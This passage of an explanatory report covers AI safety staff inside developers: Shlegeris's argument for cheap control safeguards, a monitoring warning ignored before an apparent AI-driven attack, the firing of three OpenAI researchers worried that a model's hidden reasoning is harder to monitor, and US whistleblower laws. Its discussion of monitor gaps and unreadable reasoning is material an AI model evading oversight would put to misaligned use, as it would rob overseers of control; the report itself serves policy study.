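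### Ten people at a careless developer

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, writes in *Ten people on the inside* (2025) that even a small group of insiders might reduce the danger. He imagines a company in a hurry whose leaders occasionally talk about AI risk but don't take misaligned models seriously, though ten of its employees do.

These ten people could gather evidence to convince colleagues of the risk, research how to make models trustworthy, or add safeguards. Shlegeris concentrates on safeguards, and his team at Redwood works on control, meaning measures that limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned.

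The ten safety staff have little political influence, so they have to make it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them. Their safeguards have to use few resources, and Shlegeris sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's computing power. The safeguards also have to be very easy for everyone else to follow, because managers will remove anything that slows down another team. The ten can still build something complicated, as long as nobody else has to operate it.

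Many more people who worry about catastrophe will work outside such a company than inside it, so Shlegeris wants outsiders to develop techniques that the ten people inside can use. An outside group could spend a year refining a monitor on openly available models, and an insider could then install it in a week. The chief executive wouldn't have to change her mind about risk, but at least one insider would have to want the monitor and be able to install it.

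Commenters on *Ten people on the inside* doubted that the group would get even this far. Ten people at a company with 1,000 researchers are 1% of the research staff, but one commenter thought they would more realistically get 0.3% of the computing power, since the company would see their work as less useful than other research. If Larch spent $10 billion a year on computing, the ten would get $30 million instead of $300 million. The commenter thought they could still do useful work with that.

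His main objection was that almost every useful safeguard changes someone else's work. Even asking another team for information takes up its time. He thought the best candidate for an exception was software that checks records of internal model use afterward, because nobody has to wait for it. But such software may detect an attack only after it has begun, and stopping a model before it acts usually means making someone wait.

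The company may also keep its teams apart, so that the ten never learn about the most dangerous project. It might stop hiring people who worry about misalignment because it decides they cause trouble. Another commenter pointed out that a careless company could stop the group from publishing evidence of danger and might distrust similar evidence from outside.

An exchange at OpenAI supports the worry that staff will resist safety work that slows them down. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats described this exchange in an October letter to Altman that cited the *New York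 Times*.

When OpenAI later replayed the events of July, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Designing a monitor is easier after the attack has happened, so this doesn't prove that the two employees could have prevented it. But OpenAI agreed to much heavier monitoring only after a public disaster, which suggests that the earlier warnings were accurate but didn't persuade the company to act.

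A commenter on Shlegeris's essay advises safety staff not to leave a company that has very few of them. Following this advice can make it harder for outsiders to learn that something is wrong, because staff who stay keep their influence partly by keeping quiet, whereas a public resignation would alert people. Staying makes most sense when staff can point to safeguards they have installed. If managers keep removing those safeguards, the staff who stay mostly make the company look more careful than it is.

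### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, more than a thousand employees of leading AI developers signed an open letter in July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, had coined the term "pacing" for this kind of slowdown.

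In a post that thezvi quotes, Wang counted 1,386 signatories and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all staff at the leading developers. That is far more support than Shlegeris's ten would have, though signing takes less courage than refusing to work on a model.

She described the letter as a request to the US government. An employee who persuades her own company to slow down may only help a rival take the lead, whereas a government can slow several companies at once. More than a thousand insiders therefore asked for outside action, which is evidence against the idea that a safety-minded workforce makes outside pressure unnecessary.

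The best-known company responses came in September. METR and Redwood's report on the attack had alarmed Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, who resigned days after it appeared and issued a public warning that spread widely. Dario Amodei and Altman then endorsed the idea of pacing, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a *Wall Street Journal* article.

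This sequence makes it hard to credit either side alone. OpenAI's staff helped the investigators, whose report helped prompt an insider at a rival company to speak out, and his resignation increased the public pressure on both chief executives. Because of the letter, everyone already had a word for what they wanted. But METR's autumn study of Anthropic's accelerating research showed that slowing down is much harder than endorsing a slowdown.

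### Why OpenAI fired three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. All three had been pressing the company on safety, and two had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

They were especially worried about losing the ability to read a model's chain of thought, which supplied much of what investigators know about the attack. But OpenAI's newer model, Astra, passes information through some of its layers more than once before writing the next word, so it can do more of its thinking without writing anything down. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI acknowledged in its report on Astra that Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's computation before each word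 was at most about twice as deep as GPT-4's.

An outsider's idea reached the people at OpenAI who could adopt it because an employee, Balesni, brought it to them. During the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, drafted a proposal for developers to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel whose members included Pachocki. Balesni and some colleagues then wrote a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the new proposal with him.

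On 1 September, *The Information*, a technology news site, published a story about Astra's design. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on the app Signal. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

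The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation, so talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | His work on a shared industry commitment required it, and he never shared company secrets |
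| Wang | She opened an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She told the executive about the mistake within minutes |

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), it refers to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described, and denies that they lost their jobs for raising concerns. The company told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the *Journal* that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason they lost their jobs. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself, which leaves unclear what it thinks she did wrong.

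Nobody outside OpenAI has verified either account. The company hasn't said publicly what information it accuses the three of mishandling or who received it. The three say they never got a written explanation, and all deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking any to *The Information*. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

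OpenAI had a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets. Even Anthropic keeps the design of its models from METR. Disappearing messages also prevent an employer from checking what its staff sent, although Korbak says they are a common security precaution in Silicon Valley. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI told him only that it disliked how he had communicated, and secrecy can't explain that. The company could have named the rule he broke without revealing the secret. Both sides may be partly right, since an employer can find a real violation and still punish a critic more severely than someone else.

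The researchers say the dismissals have frightened their former colleagues. Korbak said some were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His evidence is second-hand, he has an interest in the dispute, and no one has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. thezvi observed that employees still at the company had said nothing publicly. They may be afraid, or they may just be cautious about discussing a personnel matter.

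The claim is plausible even so, because it doesn't depend on who is right. As Understanding AI points out, a company that had retaliated would have good reason to deny it, so OpenAI's denial can't reassure an employee who is deciding whether to speak. She knows that three people who dealt with outside safety groups have lost their jobs, but not exactly what they did that wasn't allowed. Staff might then answer an evaluator's questions politely but volunteer nothing.

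In a letter dated 8 October, the researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning, and let safety staff talk openly with people outside. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with external groups. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Its November agreements contain such rules, including the limits on Apollo's conversations with staff. These limits protect an employee who keeps to them, but they also make it harder for her to tell Apollo something her managers don't want it to hear.

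The dismissals also drew in members of Congress, who have more power than an evaluator. In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman to promise not to fire employees for sharing safety information, though only a law could make that promise binding. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns, and gave him until 13 November to answer.

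### What whistleblower laws protect

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report something illegal. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that these laws didn't help them, because many of the risks they feared weren't illegal yet. They also said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking.

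California's SB 53 addresses both complaints. It forbids developers to punish covered employees for certain safety disclosures or to use contracts to prevent such disclosures. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would create federal protection.

| Question | California's SB 53 | Grassley's federal bill |
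|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Pending in the Senate |
| Who is covered | Employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law involving AI, and failures to deal with a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security |
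| Whom they can tell | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem | Federal officials and Congress, or people at the company with power to act |

Suppose a Larch engineer who maintains servers notices that agents have reached the internet from a test environment. Her job has nothing to do with safety incidents, so SB 53's special protection wouldn't cover her, however serious the danger. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. Grassley's bill would cover her, even after she left Larch.

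SB 53 also protects employees who warn of a danger only if the danger arises from a catastrophic risk. An employee who had warned of the Hugging Face attack in advance would have had to argue that it pointed to something much worse. She might have done better to report that OpenAI was breaking its own safety framework, since this violates the act regardless of the damage. Sayidali and colleagues say the federal standard would be easier to meet, because courts have never required workers to expect a catastrophe before they can speak.

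Neither approach appears to protect an employee who tells only a private evaluator. SB 53 lists who can receive a protected disclosure, and organisations like METR aren't included. Grassley's bill similarly mainly covers disclosures to officials and people inside the company. Courts can read such lists strictly. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation didn't cover a manager who had reported suspected violations only inside his company, because the act defined a whistleblower as someone who reports to the securities regulator.

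The whistleblower law might therefore protect an employee who takes a concern to the attorney general but not one who takes the same concern to METR, which is much better placed to understand it. Talking to an evaluator at the employer's request is ordinary work, but the law may not help the employee if the employer later decides that she said too much. Balesni's conversations with a board member and an executive had a better claim to protection than his messages to Greenblatt, provided that the danger he described was serious enough.

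Legislators could add qualified evaluators to the list of people to whom employees may disclose confidential information. If the law included only evaluators that a government had registered or licensed, employees couldn't send secrets to just anyone who claims to do safety research. The evaluators would have to keep trade secrets confidential, but they could still use what they learned to ask the developer for the right logs.

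Even covered employees may struggle to prove why they lost their jobs. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Under SB 53, once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. That could force a company to produce evidence it has kept private, but only if the employee can afford a long lawsuit.

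Grassley's bill wouldn't pay whistleblowers a reward, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), whereas the US securities regulator pays them 10–30% of the money it collects in large cases. A similar share of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would be at most $300,000. An engineer with $2 million in shares at stake would still lose heavily if she spoke up and the law failed to protect her. Congress could help her more by guaranteeing that she keeps her shares than by offering her part of such a small fine.

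In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in November. In June he and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues consider the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. One of them, Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers professionally, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the OpenAI dismissals show the danger of leaving oversight to the companies.

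Employees may also get a chance to speak without volunteering. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats have promised investigations of AI companies once they take over Congress in January, and Senator Ed Markey has predicted many subpoenas. A confidentiality agreement doesn't excuse an employee from answering one. If a committee asked OpenAI's two early critics what they had told executives about monitoring, the two could answer under oath without having approached anyone. The committee would probably need an insider's help to know whom to call and what to ask.
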